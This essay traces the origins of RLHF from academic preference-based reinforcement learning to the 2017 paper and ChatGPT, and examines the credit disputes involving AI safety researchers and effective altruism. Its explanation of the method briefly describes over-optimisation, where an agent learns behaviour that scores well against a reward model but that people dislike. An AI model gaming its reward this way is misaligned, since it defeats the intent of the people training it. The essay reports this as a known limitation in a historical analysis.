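# How the Origin of RLHF Is Used to Argue About the AI Safety Field's Independence

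## What RLHF is and why its origin is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system in which developers learn from human judgements which behaviour is better, then optimise the system to meet that standard. It became famous after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and announced that it had trained the chatbot with RLHF. Researchers worried about the long-run dangers of AI wrote much of the best-known early paper on the method, which dates from 2017, but university researchers had already been teaching machines from human feedback for years.

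People now use this history to argue about the independence of the AI safety field, which tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Much of the field's money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of resources. Supporters of the field point to RLHF as evidence that it produces machine learning methods that everyone else ends up using. Critics reply that the method already existed and that the safety researchers gave it a new name. The two sides often mean different things when they talk about who "invented" RLHF.

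### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many rounds it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. The thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After enough training it heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, although nobody programmed that rule. Somebody did have to specify the reward, which was easy in this case.

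Now suppose the owner wants the room to be comfortable, and comfort depends on the hour, the weather and who is sitting there in what clothes. Very few people could write a points rule for that, but almost anyone could say which of two evenings was more comfortable. So the owner makes a few hundred such comparisons, and an engineer trains a separate program, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score serves as the thermostat's reward during training, so the owner doesn't have to grade every evening. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF by the same three processes of collecting feedback, modelling the reward and optimising the agent's behaviour.

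*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks of this kind, such as training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. People recognise a scrambled egg when they see one, but they would struggle to define it in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a crude definition tends to produce a robot that scores well but does the task badly. Asking a person to reward every action would take far too much time, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the method uses a reward model. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, gives the example of a simulated backflip, which was less clumsy when trained with human feedback than with a reward function the researchers wrote by hand.

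A reward model only approximates the person's preferences, so an agent that optimises hard against it can find behaviour that scores well but that the person would dislike. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. The usual precaution with language models is a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

When RLHF is applied to a language model, people compare the model's answers. A model trained only on web text just continues whatever text it is given. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a line about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and some other training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. The method that became standard comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022).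 OpenAI first trained the model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, then built a reward model from comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no correct answer to check against. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. The only evidence of which is better is the reader's choice. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often use the result of that check as the reward. RLHF is now one of several stages in what the industry calls post-training.

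### Two names for overlapping things

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an academic line of work established before 2017, an agent learns from comparisons of behaviours instead of a hand-written reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later and at first referred to the same concept. The earliest use the survey cites is from 2021.

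Researchers have never clearly separated the two terms. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Christiano and his co-authors used the older term for their own work, yet other researchers now cite their paper as a founding reference for RLHF. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues treats RLHF as the broader category, covering comparisons, numerical scores, corrections and comments in plain language, though they acknowledge that this is their own interpretation of how people use the terms. Other people use "RLHF" much more narrowly. In the comments under Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader complains that some people mean a single algorithm run against a reward model, while others mean any reinforcement learning whose reward comes from human reviewers.

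The age of RLHF depends on how it is defined. If scores count as feedback, it goes back to at least 2008. If only comparisons count, it starts around 2011. If the term means a way of training chatbots, it dates to 2019 at the earliest.

### The order of events

Both sides agree on the dates. Christiano and colleagues cite the earlier academic work in their paper, and Casper and colleagues credit that paper with popularising today's standard method.

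- 2008: Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, propose letting a person train an agent by scoring its actions.
- 2011: Two academic groups independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning.
- 2015: Paul Christiano writes his first post on training AI systems with human evaluations.
- 2017: Six researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, publish *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.
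- 2019 to 2022: AI companies adapt the method to language models, first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and later in InstructGPT (2022).
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and credits RLHF in the announcement.

### Who is arguing

The AI safety community, one of three groups in the dispute, consists of researchers, funders and organisations who work on AI mainly to prevent advanced systems from causing catastrophes. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. Its ties to effective altruism are close enough that some writers hardly separate the two. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the movement, lists RLHF among effective altruism's accomplishments in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), and admits in the same passage that he is "slightly conflating" effective altruism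 with its neighbours. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes the same people much less sympathetically, as a small but vocal set of practitioners and academics who expect superintelligence, with a broader coalition of effective altruists around them.

Academic reinforcement learning researchers had a different motivation. Knox and Stone wanted people to be able to pass knowledge to a learning agent quickly, without knowing how the agent learns. This is a practical problem that can interest researchers whatever their views on human extinction. The academic researchers have the most obvious claim to priority because they published first.

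AI-ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already do to people, such as biased outputs or leaks of private information. RLHF interests them because people have to supply the feedback. OpenAI has reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, a figure that Casper and colleagues cite when discussing how the choice of evaluators can bias a model. Someone who starts from that figure will want to know whose preferences the system learned, and may be impatient with an account of RLHF as a step towards controlling superintelligence.

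These groups overlap a good deal. Christiano is the person safety advocates name most often, and TIME called him one of RLHF's "principal architects". He also holds a doctorate in learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished it in 2017, went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper by Casper and colleagues is just as mixed, with authors from MIT, Berkeley and ETH Zurich alongside others from Apollo Research and EffiSciences, two organisations in the safety community. Its authors also include Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, whose work on robots that learn from human feedback appears in the academic surveys. So "the safety people" and "the academics" are useful labels for positions in the argument but rather poor ones for individuals.

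### Two meanings of independence

When someone says that RLHF shows the safety field to be independent, or shows that it isn't, the obvious reply is: independent of what?

The AI safety field's independence may mean independence from effective altruism, the claim that the field's ideas hold up without the movement's people, money or worldview. People who claim this are usually defending the field against guilt by association. They argue that if the movement disappeared or turned out to be wrong about most things, the technical work would still be sound and other people would still have reason to do it.

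The safety field's independence can also mean independence from mainstream machine learning, in the sense that the field has produced ideas of its own and does not only rename or apply those of others. The opposing charge is that the field is redundant, because its useful output may be ordinary machine learning that mainstream researchers would have produced anyway.

A single fact about RLHF can support one of these claims and weaken the other. For example, academics with no stake in effective altruism published closely related methods years earlier. This suggests that the ideas don't need the movement, which supports the field's independence from effective altruism, but also that they weren't the safety field's own, which weakens the case for its independence from mainstream machine learning. Anyone arguing for both kinds of independence, or against both, therefore has to be careful about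 which facts they rely on.

### What "invented" runs together

The word "invented" causes similar trouble because it covers at least four questions: who had the idea, who made it work, who applied it to language models, and who made it a product. Each question may have a different answer. An advocate who says safety researchers made the method work and a critic who says they didn't think of it first can both be right.

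The idea behind RLHF is the hardest part to credit to anyone. Christiano and colleagues say that others had considered the basic approach before them. Casper and colleagues find its roots in revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. Lambert traces the thinking behind reward functions to a French logic manual of 1662. Who deserves credit therefore depends on how specifically the idea is defined. The general idea of learning from people's choices is centuries old, but training an agent on a learned model of someone's comparisons is recent enough to have identifiable authors.

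Making a known idea work is a different achievement from proposing it. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) claims the former, describing its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Christiano has since said that the project grew partly out of his own long-running thinking about what a solution to alignment might look like. It also drew on a community of people, especially in robotics, who had worked on learning values from humans, "normally in much simpler settings", he told TIME.

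The 2017 work on robots and video games was still far from a chatbot. Lambert gives much of the credit for what followed to the 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, because it settled many of the terms that RLHF researchers now use, although it tested models on tasks unlike today's. Researchers later applied RLHF to summarising, following instructions and answering questions with the help of a web browser.

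ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, according to a UBS study. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited the chatbot to OpenAI researcher John Schulman's team. Participants disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. One held that it was practically the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Another thought the excitement came mainly from a chat window that was free and easy to use, and that a model trained with cruder tricks would have impressed journalists and investors about as much.

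## The safety advocates' case: RLHF as their community's contribution

Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* in November 2023. The movement had allied itself with a cryptocurrency billionaire who turned out to be a fraud, and effective altruists had just taken part in a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive. Alexander complained that people across the political spectrum seemed to think the movement had done nothing else, so he listed what it had achieved in about ten years.

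The essay relies mainly on global health. Alexander estimates that effective altruism has saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, a figure he repeats often. The AI part of the list comes later and begins with "Developed RLHF", which he describes as "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". He then lists a variant of RLHF in which an AI system gives the feedback, the founding of AI safety as a field, and a part in founding Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

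RLHF makes sense as the first entry because it is a working technique. Someone who finds talk of superintelligence silly can still agree that ChatGPT is useful, and may be surprised to hear who worked on it. Many of the other AI entries are about influence, such as seats on a company's board or sway over legislation, and a reader who thinks the movement is misguided will count those against it.

Alexander says openly that he lists an achievement if effective altruists "either provided the funding or did the work". He admits that he counts two neighbouring groups as part of the movement, rationalism, a community devoted to reasoning better, and what he calls "AI doomerism", the fear that AI will destroy humanity. His rule doesn't allow for partial credit, however many other people shared in a contribution.

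Alexander says without qualification that the effective altruism movement "developed" RLHF, but he is more careful elsewhere in the list. The campaigns against caged hens claimed 800 million birds between them, and he claims only 400 million because some of the organisations involved had no tie to effective altruism. He says the movement "supported" trials of malaria vaccines and "helped" to found Anthropic.

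### The footnote

Alexander defends the RLHF entry in a footnote. He says that OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper and that at least two of its six authors, including the lead author, Paul Christiano, call themselves effective altruists. He adds that the first human feedback came from volunteers Christiano found among rationalists and effective altruists.

The claim about OpenAI's safety team is wrong as it stands. The 2017 paper lists three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg), and two from OpenAI (Christiano and Dario Amodei). Tom Brown, another co-author, gave only a private email address. Christiano and his colleagues thank both companies in the acknowledgments for encouraging the collaboration.

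This mistake weakens OpenAI's claim to the method more than the safety community's. Leike was working on alignment at DeepMind at the time, according to *Jan Leike*, a biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Alexander would have been more accurate, and his case slightly stronger, if he had written that safety researchers at two rival companies produced the paper together. A group that works across companies looks more like a research community and less like one employer's staff.

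He cautiously counts two effective altruists among the authors, adding that he isn't sure and that there may be more. He doesn't name the second, and he says in another footnote that he can't tell whether Amodei is an effective altruist, so he presumably means somebody else. He didn't know the allegiance of the other four authors. If he had treated RLHF the way he treated the hens, he might have claimed a third of the credit for it, or perhaps more, because Christiano was the lead author.

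The story about volunteers doesn't match the paper. Christiano and colleagues report that contractors supplied the feedback in their main experiments. The contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of short video clips, at three to five seconds a pair. The acknowledgments thank four of them by name. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for two of the simulated robots, because they were short of time, and for new behaviours such as the backflip. Alexander may have been thinking of an earlier trial, and a contractor can also be an effective altruist. But the story adds very little to the case even if it's true, because testing a technique doesn't amount to developing it. The contractors on the robot tasks knew nothing about the algorithm, and the researchers wanted a method that non-experts could use.

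The footnote leaves out money, the other half of Alexander's rule, though he could have used it. He mentions elsewhere in the essay that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, got a seat on OpenAI's board by supporting the organisation when it was still a nonprofit. The support was for OpenAI in general, so it gives the movement only an indirect share in the paper, but it would have satisfied his rule.

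The movement later funded research on human feedback more directly. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $14,459,002 for alignment projects on deep learning systems. One group of grants, for "techniques for enhancing human feedback", went to researchers including Yoav Artzi at Cornell and Samuel Bowman at New York University. The grants show that the funder regarded human feedback as a safety problem, but they came five years after the paper, so they can't support a claim about where RLHF came from.

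### From six authors to a movement

Alexander doesn't set his argument out in steps. If he did, it would look roughly like this:

1. RLHF was the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT.
2. RLHF began with the 2017 paper.
3. Members of the AI safety community wrote that paper.
4. When members of a community do a piece of work, the community has done it.
5. So the AI safety community developed RLHF.
6. The AI safety community is, near enough, part of effective altruism.
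7. So effective altruism developed the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT.

Step 4 moves from "members of the community wrote it" to "the community developed it." Alexander never states this step, but his rule for counting depends on it, and it is false in general. If two of the six engineers who design a bridge are Methodists, nobody would say that Methodism built the bridge. But suppose the local Methodists had spent years insisting that the river needed a crossing, while most engineers were busy with other things, and the two engineers took up the problem for that reason. Then it seems fair to give the Methodists some credit. So besides shared membership, the advocate has to show that the community's concerns had something to do with the work.

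The 2017 paper itself contains evidence of that. On the first page, Christiano and colleagues connect the difficulty of writing reward functions with recent worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the dangers of advanced AI, and *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others. They write that being able to communicate our real objectives to AI agents would be a significant step towards addressing these worries. Christiano's later account of his reasons agrees with this. Citing Bostrom was not an obvious way to impress machine learning reviewers in 2017, which weakens the sceptical reply that researchers often embellish their introductions.

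Christiano's comments to TIME also give some support to the idea that the community mattered. He said that in 2012 the subject naturally attracted only people who were "really obsessed with humanity's long-term future" or unusually enthusiastic about AI. If he's right, few people were likely to take up the problem, and a good share of them belonged to the safety community.

Step 6, which treats the safety community as part of effective altruism, needs a separate defence. Alexander offers one when he argues that movements are coalitions. In his view, the few people who care about neglected tropical diseases tend to be the same people who care about superintelligence, because they choose their causes by the same kind of analysis. RLHF would then be a product of effective altruism's way of thinking, even if some of the people who developed it never used the label. But Christiano's remark to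 TIME suggests that a person could also come to alignment out of unusual excitement about AI, without ever comparing it with other causes such as malaria nets.

How far someone wants to follow the argument depends on which kind of independence they care about. A person defending the safety field's independence from effective altruism should stop at step 5, because step 6 credits the movement with the field's best-known technique. Alexander is defending effective altruism, so he wants the tie to be close. The case for independence from mainstream machine learning depends on step 2, which academic critics dispute because university researchers had published related methods years before.

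Advocates can better defend their case against that attack by pointing to what happened after 2017. Christiano told TIME that once the work on robots and games had gone well, the next step was to adapt it to language models, and that this happened alongside or slightly before the training of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he helped develop InstructGPT and ChatGPT, according to his MATS biography. So some of the same safety researchers stayed with the method for years, from simulated robots to a commercial chatbot. "Developed" can mean bringing something from an early form to a working one, and in that sense the safety community can have developed RLHF without having thought of it first. This is probably the strongest version of the case. It doesn't depend on volunteers or on counting effective altruists, though it credits the safety community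 with a large share of the work, not all of it.

### Other people who tell the story

The 2023 TIME profile of Christiano opens with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so destroyed what he loved. Midas used to feature in thought experiments about AI systems that follow instructions too literally. According to the profile, people who work on alignment no longer worry about this, because they can now train a system on human rankings instead of telling it exactly what to do. The interviewer refers to "the invention of RLHF". The profile uses this story to show that alignment research has solved a real problem and that Christiano is worth listening to about dangerous models. By then he had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

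The part about Midas goes too far, because over-optimising a reward model is the same problem on a smaller scale. Christiano was more modest about his work than his interviewer was. He said he had gone to OpenAI partly to help start experimental research on alignment and to "implement some very basic stuff that really should happen".

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, goes further, describing himself as "the co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback" on his personal website, which he has kept up to date into 2026. He lists this as one item in his scientific record, between his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and his earlier job at Google, and doesn't mention a movement there.

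Amodei went further in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*. He said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a by-product of safety research. He and his future co-founders had developed RLHF to control AI models better, but it didn't work on models as small as GPT-1, so they needed larger ones to test it on. Amodei tells this story to show that safety and progress are intertwined. That conclusion suits his company, Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful models in the world and says it does so for the sake of safety. The story also greatly expands the claim, since it credits the safety community with the large language models as well as the method that made them usable.

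There are reasons to be careful with this version. Christiano didn't join Anthropic when his colleagues left to found it, so a story about Amodei and his co-founders leaves out the lead author, along with the three authors from DeepMind. Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, has recalled that the safety team also wanted to build larger models to forecast where AI was going, so that other people would take the team's worries seriously. And many people outside the safety community worked on GPT. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay published on effective altruism's main online forum, blames Amodei and seven of his collaborators for speeding up AI. Yet its author admits that the essay wrongly implies that Amodei and others from the safety community developed GPT by themselves, and points to the involvement of Ilya Sutskever, who was already famous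 for his work on neural networks. Critics who blame the safety community and advocates who praise it both have to generalize from a few members to the whole group.

Leike's biography at MATS gives another version, in which he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind. The programme pairs new researchers with experienced ones, so the line is there to show that he is worth learning from. Leike himself has used RLHF to argue for something more ambitious, that people can solve alignment. He accepts that the techniques behind InstructGPT may not be enough to control a superintelligence. But he thinks their success is still evidence, because there would be more reason for pessimism if researchers had failed to align even the current systems. This argument would work just as well if people outside the safety community had invented RLHF.

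Alexander credits a movement, TIME credits Christiano, Amodei credits himself and his co-founders, and Leike's biography credits Leike. Because the paper has six authors, these accounts can all be true as long as none of them calls one person "the inventor". The claims about individuals are also easier to defend than Alexander's, because they don't depend on step 4.

### Doubts inside the movement

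Other effective altruists soon questioned whether RLHF belonged on a list of achievements, without disputing who wrote the paper. One critic, who considered AI the most important cause, pointed out that the RLHF entry was controversial among safety researchers and that Alexander had barely tried to show that the AI achievements he listed had done more good than harm.

For people who think this way, the answer matters a great deal. The 200,000 lives central to Alexander's essay are about 0.0025 per cent of the people now alive. If RLHF raised the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel out all the lives saved by malaria nets, even without counting future generations.

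The worry is that RLHF made AI more attractive to investors before anyone knew how to make it safe. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 essay, tried to estimate the effect. The commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. This was one person's guess, with no calculation that others could check. A safety researcher who shares the worry could accept all of Alexander's entry and still regret that it is true.

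Some of Alexander's own readers had the same thought. One compared the story to a Greek tragedy, in which the hero brings about his fate by trying to escape it. Another answered that effective altruists had clearly had a large effect on AI, whether or not it was a good one. When two effective altruists went through the eleven AI entries to see which were really about gaining power, one counted three and the other counted eight. Both left RLHF out of the count and accepted it as a technical achievement.

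The dispute about harm creates a problem for the advocates' case, because Alexander can't use one of Christiano's defences of RLHF. Christiano argued in his essay that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. If so, RLHF can't have done much to speed up the race, but it also can't have been the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, which was Alexander's reason for putting it at the top of his list. The more RLHF mattered commercially, the more credit its developers deserve for ChatGPT and the more responsibility they bear for what followed.

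An advocate could also take a middle position, that RLHF did a lot to make ChatGPT behave well, but that companies would have found some cruder way to sell a chatbot at about the same time without it. This would let advocates claim much of the credit and avoid much of the blame, but it depends on a guess about what other people would have done.

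## The critics' case: an older method under a new name

Critics of the advocates' story object for different reasons. Academic critics say that RLHF continues research that universities had been doing for years, so the safety community can't claim it as its own. AI-ethics critics, who mostly don't discuss the history, say that training a chatbot to please its users is ordinary product work, and that talk of safety makes it sound nobler than it is.

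Between them, the critics make three claims:

- RLHF is not new.
- RLHF is inadequate, because it doesn't make AI systems safe or ethical.
- RLHF serves products, because what it mainly does is make chatbots easier to sell.

Only the critics' claim that RLHF is not new concerns its origin. Their other claims could be true no matter who invented it. RLHF could help sell chatbots even if the safety community invented it, and it could work even if it dates back to 2011.

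### How researchers tell the history

Researchers' histories of RLHF give the 2017 paper a smaller role than Scott Alexander does. Kaufmann and colleagues describe learning from human feedback as a long-standing subfield of reinforcement learning. They cite researchers who trained agents using rewards from people (2001), advice about what to do (2005), and criticism of the agents' actions (2010). They date RLHF "in its modern guise" to the two academic groups of 2011. By 2017 there was enough of this earlier work for other researchers to publish a survey of it, so Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on what came afterwards. They list the 2017 paper among the successful applications of RLHF, alongside work on image generation and robotics.

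Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, also co-wrote one of the two papers from 2011. He has about as good a reason as anyone to feel overlooked, but the survey is mild on the subject. He and his co-authors accept much of the safety community's view of what the method is for, and call RLHF "an important early step towards aligning agents with human values".

The history of the name gives critics more support. Christiano and his co-authors can't have renamed the field in 2017, because they used the older term. According to Lambert, researchers regularly called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences" for some years afterwards. The early uses of "RLHF" that Kaufmann and colleagues cite date from 2021 and 2022 and all come from Anthropic or OpenAI. So companies with close ties to the safety community seem to have given the method its current name, four years after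 the 2017 paper and ten years after the academic work. Jan Leike worked on the method before and after the name changed.

The safety community may not have been able to rename things at will. In 2016 Christiano introduced the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" for an agent that receives feedback on only some of its experiences, and Amodei and others discussed it in *Concrete problems in AI safety* the same year. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers now seem to use that term less. "RLHF" probably caught on because OpenAI used it to explain ChatGPT, which millions of people were trying out.

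Still, the new name changed how the older work looks. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten kinds of feedback and mark which ones each term covers. "Preference-based reinforcement learning" covers four, all of them comparisons or rankings, while "RLHF" covers all ten. The older academic field therefore appears as a special case of RLHF, which grew out of it. A student who learns the subject from this table could easily think RLHF came first, although the survey explains the origins clearly.

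The new name is hard to defend on technical grounds. Kaufmann and colleagues say that, in practice, people associate RLHF with reward models and large neural networks, and the older term with methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from comparisons. But Christiano and his co-authors used a reward model and large neural networks under the older name, and the 2017 survey of the academic work also counted reward learning as part of the field.

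### "Popularized" and "introducing"

Casper and colleagues word their account more carefully than most. They say the 2017 paper "popularized" the standard method and played a key role in directing deep reinforcement learning researchers towards feedback, and they cite papers from 2007 and 2008 for earlier uses of the idea in machine learning. On this account, Christiano and his co-authors didn't invent the method, but they did much more than publicize it, because they changed what other people worked on. An advocate could be content with that contribution.

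Lambert is less consistent. In a single paragraph of his book's short history, he describes the 2017 paper both as "an application of RLHF", which implies that RLHF already existed, and as work "introducing RLHF". Just before this, he names Knox and Stone's TAMER as one of the first approaches similar to modern RLHF. Lambert is writing a textbook and has no obvious stake in the quarrel over credit, so his wording shows how easily a fair-minded expert can switch between using "RLHF" for the general idea and for a particular recipe.

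Lambert also says that he deliberately concentrates on the recent work that led to ChatGPT, and he refers readers who want a fuller list to the academic surveys. A historian who works backwards from ChatGPT will get to InstructGPT, then the 2019 paper on language models, then the 2017 paper by Christiano and his co-authors, and might well stop there. Someone who starts with the problem of teaching machines from human judgements and works forwards, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, will come across a dozen other people before reaching the 2017 paper. Both histories can be accurate, but only the first makes that paper look like the beginning.

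Lambert also describes motives that have little to do with catastrophe. He says RLHF emerged mainly as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify, and that the field began with the question of whether basic preference signals could be enough to solve hard problems. Researchers later proposed reward models as a way to study alignment, "rather than just a tool for solving RL problems". This account comes about as close as any of these histories to placing the safety purpose after the method.

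Lambert's description seems right about the general idea, since Knox and Stone weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. But it is misleading about the 2017 paper, because Christiano and his co-authors cited worries about misaligned AI on their first page. Lambert may have been thinking of the following year, when Leike and others proposed reward models as a general approach to aligning AI systems. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of RLHF on language models to that proposal.

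### An old pedigree as a warning

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace RLHF back much further than the other historians do. They call it "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains", including philosophy, economics, psychology and engineering. In 1662, French logicians argued that decisions should weigh both how good or bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham later claimed that everything in life could be weighed this way, and in 1931 Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* gave the idea its first quantitative form. Psychologists who studied how animals learn contributed the notion of reward. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out an equation for the value of a long series of decisions, which most reinforcement learning still depends on. The usual way of turning comparisons into scores comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

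On this timescale the 2017 paper is a minor development. Lambert and colleagues mention it under "early work in RLHF", alongside the academic survey from the same year. They want to find assumptions that the designers of RLHF inherited from older fields without noticing, not to take credit away from anyone.

Their main example is the reward. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, such as moving a machine with as little energy as possible. An engineer can measure energy, and there is usually a best answer. Human preferences, by contrast, drift over time, conflict with one another, and depend on things like how the choices appear on a screen. A reward model reduces them to a single number, and training then optimizes for that number as if it were a physical measurement. Some economists doubt that preferences can be measured at all, or even that they exist in the form the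 method needs.

Lambert and colleagues use the age of the ideas behind RLHF as a reason for caution. They argue that the old ideas brought old mistakes with them, which supports their view that RLHF is inadequate. A critic who cites their history to show that safety researchers deserve no credit is using it for a purpose Lambert and colleagues didn't have.

Lambert and colleagues do make what sounds like a charge of neglect when they complain that writing about RLHF rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from an agent's behavior. Researchers were publishing on this problem by 2000, and it is closely related to training a reward model. Lambert and colleagues attribute the omission mainly to the engineering path that led researchers to a version of RLHF that worked reliably.

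There is also a technical reason to distinguish RLHF from inverse reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs good demonstrations and struggles to produce an agent that outperforms the demonstrator. Very few people can do a backflip, but most can say which of two looks better. Researchers who say little about inverse reinforcement learning may be ungenerous to a neighbouring field, but that doesn't show they took their method from it.

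### From lineage to accusation

None of these researchers accuses Christiano and his co-authors of repackaging older work. A hostile reader can build that accusation from the facts in their histories of RLHF, but it would be unfair to attribute it to Kaufmann, Lambert or Casper.

Critics would have to show that the safety researchers hid, or at least failed to mention, what they owed to others. A lineage alone isn't enough, because nearly every method has one. The 2017 paper is poor evidence of concealment or neglect, because it cites its predecessors, uses their name for the field, and says that other people had already considered the basic approach.

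Christiano and his co-authors cited the academics in their paper. The InstructGPT researchers, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, cited that paper, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT referred readers to InstructGPT. A reader who follows only the most prominent link at each step may never reach the academic work from 2011. By the time Alexander wrote that effective altruists "developed RLHF", a good deal of credit had moved from universities to the safety community without anyone having to lie.

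This grievance is real but modest, and it doesn't apply only to the safety community. Lambert came to RLHF from a doctorate in robotics and built his first RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and he also calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference". Researchers of all kinds tend to cite the version of an idea they used.

The safety side also replies that applying an old idea at a new scale can be a contribution. Computer scientists usually accept this outside debates about effective altruism. The basic algorithms of reinforcement learning were decades old when researchers at DeepMind combined them with large neural networks to build AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. People don't normally call AlphaGo a repackaging of work from the 1980s. A critic who dismisses the 2017 paper because the idea was old needs to explain why AlphaGo is different.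 He might be able to if very little had to change to make human feedback work with large networks. Establishing that would require comparing the technical details of the paper and its predecessors, because the idea's lineage alone doesn't show how much had to change.

### Institutional credit

Prizes also show who gets the credit. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) announced that the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, would go to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who developed the foundations of reinforcement learning in a series of papers beginning in the 1980s. The announcement describes AlphaGo as the most prominent example of what the field has achieved. It calls ChatGPT "another major achievement" and says the second phase of the chatbot's training used RLHF "to capture human expectations". It doesn't mention Christiano, his co-authors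 or their paper.

A critic could read this as official recognition that RLHF belongs to academic reinforcement learning. That would be especially unwelcome to the safety community because, according to Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), both laureates think current fears about AI are overblown, with some qualification about highly intelligent systems.

But the omission means very little. ACM doesn't name the people who built AlphaGo either. An organisation that gives a prize for foundational work will naturally mention famous systems built on it without listing who built them. ACM also notes that people were training animals with rewards thousands of years ago, but that doesn't imply that this earlier practice deserves credit for ChatGPT.

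RLHF draws directly on Barto and Sutton's work and shares much more with it than vocabulary. They worked on policy-gradient methods, which gradually make an agent's better actions more probable. Lambert says researchers used algorithms of this kind in the best-known early examples of RLHF on language models.

In other respects the resemblance is weaker. The agents that ACM describes move through a changing environment, receive a signal after each step and try to maximize their long-run reward. In the usual RLHF set-up, a language model answers a prompt, receives one score for the whole answer and then moves on to an unrelated prompt. Lambert concludes that RLHF is heavily inspired by reinforcement learning but implemented very differently from the traditional kind.

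Barto and Sutton showed how an agent can learn once it has a reward, but their framework doesn't tell a designer where to get a reward for something like a good joke or a tactful reply. RLHF exists to fill that gap. The Turing Award therefore credits academics with the "reinforcement learning" in RLHF but doesn't settle who deserves credit for the "human feedback".

In May 2025, ACM gave the ACM–AAAI Allen Newell Award to Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, a co-author of TAMER (*ACM Honors Those Who Shape Technology's Future*, ACM, 2025). ACM praised his contributions to reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems, transfer learning and robotics, but didn't mention human feedback. The notice sums up his career in one sentence, so the omission doesn't show that ACM thought TAMER unimportant. Still, the award was a chance to credit an academic pioneer of human feedback with a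 part in the chatbot boom, and ACM's notice didn't do so.

### "Product development in disguise"

The ethics critics start from the chatbots rather than the literature. In her 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, Jessica Dai criticizes what alignment research had become by then. She argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise" and that RLHF is "almost exactly tailored to build better products".

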